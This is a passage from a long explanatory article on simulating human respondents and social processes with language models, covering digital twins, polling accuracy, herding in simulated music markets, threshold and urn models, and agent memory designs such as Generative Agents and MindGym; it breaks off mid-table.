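The revision by Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' checks on 200 of the original participants. Twins built from demographic data agreed with the person 61 percent of the time, but with a simulation that knew nothing about the person 75 percent of the time. Twins built from both interview and survey data agreed more with the person (73 percent) than with that simulation (64 percent). It seems that rich data can make a twin more specific to the person if they are relevant to the question. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would not be worth paying for if the task is about exercise. Three of them have founded a company that sells simulations, although the study was designed and first analysed before then.

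Polling organisations have run their own tests. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that the twins' estimates came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They did the work for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result.

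Elections test synthetic data against results nobody knows beforehand. In 14 Senate races in November 2026, synthetic data was less accurate than averages of ordinary polls, but not useless. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that the synthetic data missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points (as a root mean square), compared with 6.4 for the polling averages.

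### Too alike within groups, too different between them

Simulated people vary too little. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes. The Pew Research Center also says that AI estimates understate how much people disagree. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulations also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers nearly universal. Both faults can occur together. If a model has almost every older renter support the strike and almost every younger one oppose it, the groups are too far apart and the people within each group are too alike.

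Stereotyping also makes simulated people's views too predictable from their politics. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among Park and colleagues' participants but 0.57 among their demographic twins. Using interviews and survey answers lowered the twins' correlation to 0.38.

Part of the uniformity comes from how researchers collect the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which a model gave the same answer in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call how the answers should be distributed, the same model correctly gave a 70/30 split between the two options. Asking for the distribution directly cut the gap to human results by more than half. This method needs no memory or agent loop, but it produces only a distribution for a group, not individual respondents.

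Models also answer knowledge questions correctly more often than the people they simulate. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated older people in France, Germany and Spain and asked them about saving for retirement. Personas based on demographics gave too many correct answers to arithmetic and finance questions and said "don't know" too rarely. Personas with about 175 survey answers each had the same problem to a lesser degree.

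Garzón and colleagues also repeated an American study of what predicts retirement saving. Both kinds of persona reproduced the separate effects of financial knowledge, risk tolerance and thinking about the future. Only the personas with survey answers reproduced the interactions between these factors, and even then some effects had the wrong size or direction. This fits the pattern in Cui and colleagues' replications. It is also a reason to be careful with demographic silicon samples in particular, because researchers who want to know whether a policy works differently for different people need to estimate interactions.

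Finally, answers depend on how the researcher asks. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, cite evidence that the persona, the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the format of the response all affect simulated behaviour. Human respondents react to wording too, so some sensitivity is realistic, but a simulation is only useful here if it reacts to the same changes in the same way. Peng and colleagues tested whether the twins shared people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The twins did so strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new version, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic one.

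### From saying to doing

Social scientists have long known that people's stated attitudes are an imperfect guide to their behaviour. A model that simulates people's attitudes correctly may therefore still get their behaviour wrong. It may also make attitudes and behaviour match more or less closely than they do in people.

Park and colleagues' games are the clearest example of the first problem. In one, the trust game, a player decides how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to return. The interviews and surveys made the twins better at predicting a person's attitudes and personality, but no better at predicting what that person did with the money. If anything, these twins' predictions correlated less with individual choices (0.45 to 0.50) than those of the two simpler kinds (0.56 and 0.57). Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of themselves may reveal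 their values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The twins also favoured the choice that earns the most too strongly.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for attitudes, behaviour and the relationships between the two. Its 30 tests come from 15 studies of real people. One of the original experiments found that people disclose more about themselves in a casual-looking quiz than in a formal survey. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models did not reliably score higher.

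Li and colleagues' formula for scoring behaviour gives a simulation 50 if its respondents behave identically in both conditions, which means it has missed the effect completely. If 70 percent disclose in the casual condition and 50 percent in the formal one, the score is 54. Some set-ups scored above 95, which requires the behaviour to be about 63 times as common in one condition as in the other. A larger effect in the right direction raises the score regardless of the size of the human effect, so a very high score may reflect the same exaggeration that Park and colleagues measured. The behaviour is also still a single answer, since the simulated person reads a description and picks an action.

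Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, compared models' actions with people's, action by action. They obtained 31,865 shopping sessions from Amazon, with 230,965 actions by 3,526 customers who had agreed to the data collection. At each step, the model saw the current page and everything the customer had seen and done so far in the session. It then produced the next action, which could be clicking on something, typing a search, or leaving.

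The best model without special training, DeepSeek-R1, predicted the next action exactly in 11.86 percent of cases. The best Claude model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so in 11.69 percent. After Lu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on other sessions and on invented reasons for each click, it reached 17.26 percent. The training also improved its predictions of whether a session would end in a purchase. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed purchases and false alarms, was 34 percent, compared with 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

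All these models are now old, and the test is severe. A page may contain dozens of links, and a model that clicks on the second-cheapest shirt counts as wrong if the customer clicked on the cheapest. The test also had no second round like Park and colleagues', so nobody knows how often the customers would have repeated their own clicks. But the improvement from training shows that the sessions contained regularities that the untrained models had missed, even though those models sounded like shoppers.

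The same holds for what people write. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three small open models could predict how 650 users per language would reply to a post or news article. The models received either a written biography covering the user's background, style and worldview, or up to 29 of the user's earlier replies with no description, which correspond roughly to stated and revealed preferences. The earlier replies consistently worked better, and once the models had been trained on the task, the biography added nothing.

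Exact matches were rare with either method. When a post reported that NASA had declared July the hottest month on record, one user replied "LOL". The untrained model, given both the biography and the earlier replies, generated "By a landslide in the land of make believe". This matched the user's attitude but not their behaviour. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants to know how many people scoff at climate news, but it would not be for one studying how a reply affects the next reader.

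Agent loops share most of these faults because they call the same model. They inherit its narrow range, stereotypes and excess knowledge, and may carry them into every later step. But a single answer has no consequences for the simulated person, however good the model. This is true of silicon respondents and of replay, the method Lu and colleagues used. When their model clicked on the wrong product, the next test still showed it the page that the real customer had reached.

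Single answers can still be useful inside a longer simulation. Liu and colleagues' software gives simulated participants a memory by default, but lets the researcher ask a question without adding it to that memory. The answer depends on everything the participant has been through, but the question does not affect the participant's later behaviour. This is hard to do with humans, who may change their behaviour after being asked about it.

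### Are the remaining problems tractable?

In a 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues named five challenges that simulations must overcome and argued that all five are tractable. Garzón and colleagues list them as diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and generalisation. Sycophancy is the tendency to say what the user would like to hear. Alienness means reaching humanlike answers in ways that are not humanlike, and generalisation means remaining accurate in new situations. The remedies that Anthis and colleagues consider promising include prompts with more context and further training on social science data.

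Later results support them on diversity and bias. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including too little variation and overly tidy opinions. Adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between demographic twins and real people. Training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on similar material closed 69 percent, compared with 28 percent when it was trained on demographics alone, so most of the benefit came from knowing more about the people. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups also fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently these groups repeated their own answers.

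Generalising to new questions is harder. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a small model, trained on opinion surveys, that can run on a laptop, and compares it with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. On surveys like those it was trained on, the small model was about as accurate as the other two, with a total variation distance of 0.061, where lower is better. It was slightly better at predicting which way groups differ, at 84.3 percent compared with 82.9 and 80.9 percent. On new questions it was less accurate than Opus 5.5, with a distance of 0.047 compared with 0.033.

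Better general-purpose models may not help much either. Peng and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, and even then the correlation was only 0.23. In Park and colleagues' demographic simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 compressed the variation between people more than the much older GPT-4o did.

No remedy tried so far has worked for the economic games. Richer prompts did not make the twins' choices any less calculating. Training reduced the average error to 0.24, but the trained model gave nearly everyone the same answer and was now too generous. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use, to what they say about themselves.

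## Why do some researchers say that social processes need agents and not single answers?

Some problems with single answers may come from the method, not the model. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and Pokutta argue this in three steps in *Building Socially Grounded Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

1. Social mechanisms involve continuity over time, feedback and adaptation.
2. Static prompting uses the model as an isolated, stateless text generator, which excludes all three.
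3. Many limitations that people attribute to the models are therefore limitations of how researchers deploy them.

Ruth's rent strike has all three features. Her decision on day 10 depends on a letter that arrived on day 5 (continuity). The landlord sent the letter because she had told him she was undecided (feedback). If she concludes that hesitating helps her, she may hesitate on purpose at the next rent rise (adaptation). A researcher who asks a hundred separate simulations of Ruth whether they would join the strike sees none of this. Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* that even interacting agents are not enough if their world stays fixed. They want simulations in which the agents and their environment keep changing each other, with no set end.

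The argument is about mechanisms, so it does not count against the most successful static uses. The question of which of two messages persuades more readers, for example, is not about a process with feedback. The conclusion about what is to blame for the faults also depends on an unstated assumption that continuity, feedback and adaptation would repair them.

### A thousand people and two songs

A simple calculation shows how much feedback can matter. Suppose that 1,000 people each choose between two new songs, A and B. In one version, everyone chooses alone, with a probability of 0.5 for each song. In the other, people choose one at a time and copy earlier choices, picking A with a probability equal to its share of the choices so far. The count starts with one choice of each song so the first person has something to copy. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, because it is like repeatedly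 drawing a random ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

The first newcomer picks A with probability 1/2. The second finds A's share at either 2/3 or 1/3, depending on the first one's choice. Before anyone has chosen, the second newcomer's probability of picking A is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. The thousandth newcomer's probability is also 1/2. But the two versions are very different for the group.

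| | Choosing alone | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's overall probability of choosing A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of A's final share | 0.016 | 0.29 |
| Chance that A ends up with 45 to 55 percent | 99.9 percent | 10 percent |
| Chance that one song gets at least 90 percent | Practically zero | 20 percent |
| A's expected final share if 8 of the first 10 people choose it | 50 percent | 75 percent |

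The last row is an example of path dependence, where the outcome depends on what happened first. A lucky start for A lasts when people copy others, but when they choose alone, the next 990 choices outweigh it.

The variance of A's share among n people is

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where p is each person's overall probability of choosing A and ρ is the correlation between any two people's choices. When people choose alone, ρ is 0. In the urn it is 1/3, which makes the variance 334 times as large. A researcher who asks simulated people one by one which song they prefer can estimate p as precisely as she likes, but learns nothing about ρ. This is the best case for the claim that isolated answers exclude something essential.

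### The Music Lab

Real people also copy one another, though less mechanically than the urn. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, the Music Lab, where participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with zero downloads and developed separately, so the researchers could observe the same process eight times.

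In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group, whose members chose alone. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs by popularity. Quality mattered, unlike in the urn. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

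Salganik and colleagues conclude that a market with social influence does more than add up preferences that people already have. Knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove the unpredictability that social influence creates. This limits the use of digital twins for forecasting. Perfect twins of all the participants, each questioned alone, would have identified the independent group's favourites but not the winner in any particular world.

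### Feedback without elaborate agents

A simulation does not necessarily need agents with memories and plans. A researcher could ask the model separate questions such as "Song A has 70 percent of the choices so far. Which do you pick?", covering every possible share, and store the probability of choosing A as a curve. Ordinary code could then simulate the thousand newcomers by drawing each choice from the curve. A curve that is flat at 0.5 gives independent choices, and one that always equals A's share gives the urn. Each call to the model is stateless, and only a counter in the code keeps track of earlier choices.

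Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did this for political posts that spread through a social network. They instructed a small open model, mistral:7b, to act as a user who tries to maximise engagement. They showed it a post, told it that m of the k accounts the user follows supported the post, and asked whether it would reshare it. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of m and k, or about two million queries per post. The share of yes answers is f(m, k).

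In their network, an agent that declines gets another chance whenever more of its contacts share the post. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore 1 minus the probability that it declined every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if the probabilities at one, two and three sharing contacts were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, F would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.75. Baumann and Starnini then ran full simulations, in which the model made every decision for 1,000 agents. Random draws from the stored curves closely reproduced the results, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

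As Baumann and Starnini say, this agreement is expected, since the agents were given only the post, m and k. The method fails if the researcher leaves out something that the model responds to. The model's probability of sharing a post was at most 0.01 when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A curve based only on the percentage of contacts who shared the post treats these cases as the same. Such curves mispredicted the cascades, and the errors grew as the agents' numbers of contacts became more unequal.

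A stored table of model responses can account for agents' memory if that memory is short enough. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which two agents meet, each says one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers a fixed number of recent encounters. Flint and colleagues obtained the model's word probabilities for every possible memory, then simulated large populations without calling the model again. The results agreed closely with simulations that did call it.

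Each encounter in this game can go four ways, so an agent that remembers five encounters could have any of 4⁵ = 1,024 different memories, and one that remembers ten could have any of over a million. Nobody could list everything Ruth might remember after ten days of free conversation. Baumann and Starnini note that their formula no longer holds once agents remember, because an agent's successive decisions then depend on one another.

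Flint and colleagues also found that first choices can be misleading. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but in groups of six or more it tended to settle on "gay". A researcher who relied on isolated answers would have predicted the wrong word, as Haase and colleagues would expect. Single answers would still have been enough to predict the right word if the researcher had asked for the model's choice with every possible memory.

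Sometimes a single number summarises the whole curve. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed models the current opinions of everyone else in a group and recorded which of two opinions they adopted. Let m now be the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of adopting the first opinion was close to

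P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function and β measures the pull of the majority. Suppose 60 percent hold the first opinion, so that m is 0.2. With β at 0.5, the next agent adopts it with probability 0.55, which is less than 0.60, so the majority tends to shrink. With β at 2 the probability is 0.69, and the majority tends to grow. The dividing line is β = 1.

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every simulation, while GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Those models are old, and one finding from 2024, that the majority's pull weakens as groups grow, has not held up for newer ones. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested three later models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the pull stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew. They also added a second number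 for the model's built-in preference between the opinions. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) adapted a similarly compact rule from the physics of magnets. It predicted group behaviour on questions and types of network that they had not used to fit it.

Haase and colleagues could accept all of this, because a program that puts the running total into the next prompt is no longer static. The researcher still has to change the deployment to get a social process. But the change may take only a loop and a counter, which is much less than the upper levels of Haase and Pokutta's scale suggest.

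Data from real people also suggest that feedback can work without individual memories. In *MF-LLM*, Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated how users of the Chinese social network Weibo responded to news events and rumours. One model keeps a running summary of how the population is reacting. Another writes each user's response from the user's profile and the summary, and the new responses go into the next summary. This cut the KL divergence from the real responses, a measure of how much two distributions differ, by 47 percent compared with methods that lacked the summary. Some of the improvement probably came from training both models on real responses. Leaving out either the training or the summary made the results worse.

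A stored curve covers only the options that the researcher thought of. Ruth's neighbours might propose paying the rent into a blocked account instead of withholding it. The researcher has to let them talk to find out whether they would propose this and whether the idea would spread.

### Faults that survive in the loop

The claim that deployment is to blame for many faults is harder to defend. For instance, simulated people vary too little, and feedback can make this much more harmful. In a threshold model of the kind the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, a hundred tenants are considering a strike. One will join regardless, another once one person has joined, another once two have, and so on up to ninety-nine. Each tenant who joins brings in the next, until all hundred are on strike. But if a language model plays all the tenants and gives each of them the average threshold,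 49.5, nobody goes first and there is no strike.

In a survey about thresholds, the model would have got the average exactly right, but inside the loop its lack of variation changes the result from a hundred strikers to none. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a review of 21 studies, concludes that the models' tendency towards common patterns fundamentally limits what they can simulate. Most of the studies checked whether the average matched people's. Fewer checked the spread, and those that did usually found less diversity than among humans. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), based on a review of 39 papers, lists missing memory and identical model weights as separate pitfalls. Memory may help agents become more different from one another if they have different experiences, but they still share the same weights.

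*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reran the Music Lab with 13 models. Each model played 12,960 listeners with different backgrounds and musical tastes. The listeners chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. As in the original, some chose alone and the others saw the counts from their own world.

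The models had all the feedback that Haase and colleagues ask for, but they copied more than people did. On average, their recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent choice as human downloads did when songs were in random order, and four times as far when songs were in order of popularity. Human listeners also corrected themselves, with later downloads matching the independent ranking better than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 human worlds across the two experiments. The models showed no such consistent trend.

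The comparison with humans is rough, because the models read lyrics and recommended songs, while people listened to the music and downloaded it. The comparison between models is cleaner and more relevant here. All 13 ran in the same loop with the same songs, so the deployment cannot explain why they differed. When songs were listed by popularity, GPT-5's choices differed from independent choices about as much as people's did, and the small Gemma 3 4B's differed more than eight times as much. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability usually herded less. A researcher who wanted more humanlike results could therefore have improved them greatly by changing only the model.

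The way a model is deployed explains some faults. For example, one model gave the same answer in 200 separate calls but could describe the correct split when asked. However, a better single prompt fixed that problem without an agent.

Using several agents does not guarantee the features that Haase and colleagues consider essential. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, Emanuele La Malfa, Gabriele La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that many systems described as multi-agent lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. Michael Wooldridge, who co-wrote the 1995 definition of an agent, also co-wrote this paper.

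### Too human to model

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, raise a different worry, which would remain even if the models' technical faults disappeared. A model of society is useful because it leaves things out, and language-model agents put them back in. They illustrate this with the Bass model, which marketing researchers have used since 1969 to describe how new products spread. If F is the share of people who have adopted the product so far, the share who adopt it in the next step is

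f = (p + qF)(1 − F),

where p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of people who already have the product. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.15, 1 percent of people adopt in the first year. Once half of them have the product, another 4.25 percent adopt in the following year. Anyone can change q, rerun the model and see what word of mouth does.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine building the same model with a hundred language-model consumers, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. Each step represents a year, but a conversation lasts minutes, so either one chat between Novy and Stony has to stand for a year of changing opinions or the simulation produces an unmanageable amount of talk. Without guidance, the two may discuss the weather or never stop talking, so the researcher has to set a topic and limit the conversation's length. She could also add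 a rule that consumers buy the product after seeing six advertisements, but that would make the conversations unnecessary.

Stony is also hard to simulate, because he must stay in character yet be able to change his mind over decades. He might instead give in at once because Novy reminds him of a shared experience that never happened. When the simulation produces a curve, there is no p or q to adjust. The researcher can rewrite the prompts, the personas or the memory system, but she will struggle to work out which change made the difference. Zeng and colleagues call the result an uncanny valley because the agents are more realistic than simple rules but still recognisably not human, and they explain less.

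This thought experiment identifies difficulties but doesn't show that they would make an actual simulation fail. Some of them come from the choice of example, since a ten-day rent strike, with one pass through the loop per day, suits conversation much better than a product that spreads over decades. Measured curves also restore some of the clarity, because De Marzo and colleagues' β plays a similar role to q, although a researcher can only measure β, not set it directly.

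Still, researchers disagree about what agents are for. Haase and Pokutta put the emergence of group patterns at the top of their scale. Zeng and colleagues recommend language-model agents mainly where emergence is not the focus and the wording matters, as in mock trials, negotiations and clinical role-play. They rate these agents as weak for explaining how individual behaviour produces a group pattern.

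### The same pattern from a different mechanism

A simulation may also produce the right group pattern for the wrong reason. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) borrows an example from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way.

The urn's results can also arise without any copying. If each run starts with a number between 0 and 1 picked at random, and all 1,000 people then choose song A independently with that probability, A's final share has exactly the same distribution as in the urn. In a simulation with language models, a detail that differs between runs, such as the wording of the instructions, could have the same effect as that number by pushing every agent the same way. A standard deviation of 0.29 across runs therefore doesn't show that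 the agents influence one another.

A researcher can distinguish the two by intervening. If she adds ten fake choices of A at the start, the expected share of newcomers who pick A rises from 1/2 to 11/12 in the urn but stays at 1/2 in the double. Salganik and Watts ran a similar test on real people in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). In an experiment with 12,207 people, they inverted the songs' popularity ranking and showed the false version to new participants. The most appealing songs eventually recovered, but for most songs the false popularity became real over time, which is strong evidence that the displayed counts influenced people.

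Zhao and colleagues grade simulations from 0 to 3 by how well they support an explanation. A Level 0 simulation merely runs, and a Level 1 simulation reproduces a pattern the researcher has defined. Level 2 requires a hypothesis about which parts of the simulation stand for which causes in the world, and Level 3 requires evidence for that hypothesis. A Level 1 simulation may be good enough for forecasts under familiar conditions, but it gives no grounds for predicting what a new policy would do, because the policy's effect depends on what causes the pattern.

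Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg in which 22 of 35 studies judged their simulations mainly by whether the behaviour seemed believable. They also warn against using evidence about individual agents to support claims about the group. For example, a test might show that Ruth remembers the landlord's letter accurately, but it would not show that strikes spread through her building for the same reasons as in a real one.

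Haase and colleagues want to specify which features of a system each social mechanism requires. That would help researchers reach Level 2 because it links parts of the software to parts of society. For Level 3, researchers could invert the counts in a simulated music market and check whether the agents respond as the people did.

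## How does an agent's memory work, and does it make behaviour more human?

Haase and colleagues consider continuity over time one of the three features essential to social processes, and agents get it mainly from memory. After nine days in the simulated building, the program has stored a long list of things that have happened to Ruth. On day 10, the model receives only the entries from that list that the code copies into the prompt. Two programs that store the same events can therefore produce different behaviour if they select different entries.

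*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes memory as a repeated cycle of writing, managing and reading. When writing, the program may merge duplicates, resolve contradictions or delete old entries as well as add new ones. Because the entries influence later actions, one bad entry can affect many decisions.

### The main designs

Most systems use one of five designs or a combination of them.

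| Design | What the model sees on day 10 | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every entry since day 1, in order | The prompt grows, and the model overlooks entries in it |
| Sliding window | The last few entries | The landlord's letter from day 5 has dropped out |
| Summary | A paragraph the model wrote about the earlier days | Details disappear each time the model rewrites it |
| Retrieval | The entries that best match the present situation | The best match is not the most useful entry |
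| Reflection | Conclusions the model drew from earlier entries | A wrong conclusion stays in the store |

An agent given its full history may miss details in the middle, because models recall information there less reliably than information at either end of a long input. Summaries can lose details through repeated compression, which Du calls summarisation drift. An assistant that handles 50 exchanges a day will have compressed a week's history at least three times. A rare but important instruction from the first day may survive the first compression but be missing after the third. In Ruth's case, the lost detail could be the date the landlord's offer expires.

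Retrieval depends on what the program searches for. If a user asks "Why did that crash?", the most similar sentence in the store may be another remark about crashing, even though the useful entry is an error log from two sessions ago. Reflection can lead to errors that sustain themselves. If the model concludes that Dennis is unreliable, Ruth may stop talking to him, and then nothing will happen that could correct the conclusion. Du suggests making the model cite specific events for each conclusion, which at least lets a researcher check it.

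### Retrieval in Generative Agents

Generative Agents, the simulated town from 2023, combined several of these designs and became a model for later systems. Its residents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose context window was too small to hold everything that happened to them. The program kept a "memory stream" for each resident, a list of short sentences such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". It stored each entry with the times when the entry was created and last retrieved.

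To choose entries for the next prompt, the program added up three numbers:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the entry, so it halves in just under six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives the event when the program stores it, such as 2 for tidying a room and 8 for asking someone out on a date. For relevance, the program converts the entry and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It then rescales all three quantities so that the lowest value of each among the entries becomes 0 and the highest 1.

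Suppose Ruth's program uses this formula on day 10, when the rent is due, and has three entries to choose from. The importance and relevance values are invented.

| Entry | Hours since retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord offers half the increase | 120 | 0.548 | 8 | 0.80 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2.00 |
| Dennis asks Ruth to pledge | 24 | 0.887 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.77 + 0.57 + 0.83 | 2.17 |
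| Ruth makes breakfast | 2 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only one entry, Ruth considers Dennis's request but not the landlord's offer when she decides. Retrieving the request also resets its recency, so it is more likely to be retrieved again, while the offer's recency continues to fall.

Because of the rescaling, an entry that the program does not select can change which entry it does select. Suppose the store also contains the original notice of the rent rise, which the program last retrieved 216 hours ago, with importance and relevance somewhere between the extremes in the table. The letter no longer has the lowest recency, so its rescaled recency rises from 0 to 0.32 and its score to 2.32. Dennis's request rises only to 2.25, so the program now selects the letter.

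### Reflection and planning

The program added a reflection whenever the importance ratings of recent events totalled more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It gave the model the 100 latest entries and asked for the three most salient questions it could answer from them. It then retrieved entries relevant to each question and asked the model for insights, citing the supporting entries by number. The insights went into the memory stream like any other entry, so later reflections could build on earlier ones.

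One resident, Klaus, was writing a research paper. Versions of him with and without reflections were asked which acquaintance they would like to spend an hour with. The version without reflections chose Wolfgang, the neighbour Klaus passed most often in his dormitory. The version with reflections had the conclusion that Klaus was passionate about research in its memory, and it chose Maria, who also did research.

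Plans kept a resident's actions consistent over a day. Without them, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, 12.30 and 1 o'clock, because lunch was a plausible action each time. The program therefore had the model outline the day in five to eight parts, divide these into hours, and then divide the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The program also stored plans in the memory stream, so a resident pursued a goal partly by remembering what it had intended to do. The model could revise plans when something happened.

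Memory and planning both failed at times. One resident, Isabella, invited twelve others to a Valentine's Day party, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, four said afterwards that they were interested but had not put the party in their plans for the day. Another resident, Tom, remembered that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was not sure there was a party.

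### What the ablation tested

The designers also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed, a method called ablation. They ran the town with the complete system for two simulated days, then interviewed the residents on topics such as themselves, their memories and their plans. The program answered each question in four ways: with all its memory, without reflections, without reflections or plans, and without any access to the memory stream. Crowdworkers who had watched a resident's two days also wrote answers in character.

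A hundred evaluators ranked the answers by believability. The designers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players. The full version scored 29.89, the version without reflections 26.88, and the version without reflections or plans 25.64. The crowdworkers scored 22.95 and the version with no memory 21.21, but the difference between these two was not statistically significant.

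Du describes this result differently, writing that without reflection the agents' behaviour degenerated into repetitive responses within 48 simulated hours. The experiment did not test that, because the town never ran without reflections and every version answered from entries that the full version had collected. The designers chose this method because separate runs would have diverged and been hard to compare.

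The ablation therefore shows that access to memories, plans and reflections made interview answers more believable. It did not test how a resident would have behaved over the two days without them. Believability also differs from accuracy, since the full program was rated more believable than people playing the same characters.

### Replay and closed-loop tests

Researchers can use replay or a closed loop to compare an agent with real people over many steps. In replay, as in Lu and colleagues' shopping test, each question continues from the person's actual history, whatever the model answered before. In a closed loop, the model's action takes effect, and the next question continues from the result.

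Replay makes it easy to compare a model with a person because both face the same situation at every step. But it also keeps the model's mistakes from affecting later steps. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance at each step of doing something no person would do. In replay it looks 95 percent humanlike, however long the test. In a closed loop, where its actions affect what happens next, its chance of getting through 20 steps without such an action is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. After the first such action, the model may be in a situation that no person in the data ever reached, and replay doesn't test what it does there.

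A replay may also give the model a history that it would hardly ever have produced. For example, the prompt might list option A as the model's previous choice, although the model would almost certainly have chosen B. This matters especially for memory, because a replayed memory contains a person's choices, while an agent in a simulation remembers its own.

### MindGym

In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) built MindGym, a set of closed-loop tests that turns 25 psychological experiments into text environments where the agent's choices have consequences. In one, the agent draws 100 cards from four decks with different gains and losses. In another, it pumps up 30 balloons, earning a point per pump but losing a balloon's points if that balloon bursts. Other tasks involve remembering letters, accepting or rejecting offers of money, and learning which of several machines pays best.

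Cao and colleagues ran three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, with five kinds of memory:

- **Stateless:** only the instructions and the current observation.
- **Cumulative:** the full history.
- **Window:** the six latest records.
- **Retrieval:** the six records that share the most words with the current observation, with ties going to the more recent.
- **Surprise:** summaries of past episodes plus the full records of the current one. The model forecasts what will happen, and an episode ends when the outcome is much more surprising than usual.

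In a closed loop, usually no person has the same history as the agent, so there is no one to compare it with. As a substitute, Cao and colleagues trained a small neural network for each task on the choices of human participants. Given any history, the network estimates how likely a person would be to choose each option next. On participants not seen in training, the networks' accuracy was on average 37.6 percentage points above chance.

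An agent's score is the average logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the agent's choices. Cao and colleagues rescaled it so that 0 is the score of random choices and 1 is the average score of real people. Memory seemed to help a great deal, as the average score across the 23 tasks with distinct options rose from 0.664 without memory to 0.885 with it.

| Memory | Score: GPT-5.6 Luna | Score: DeepSeek | Score: Qwen | Divergence: DeepSeek | Divergence: Qwen |
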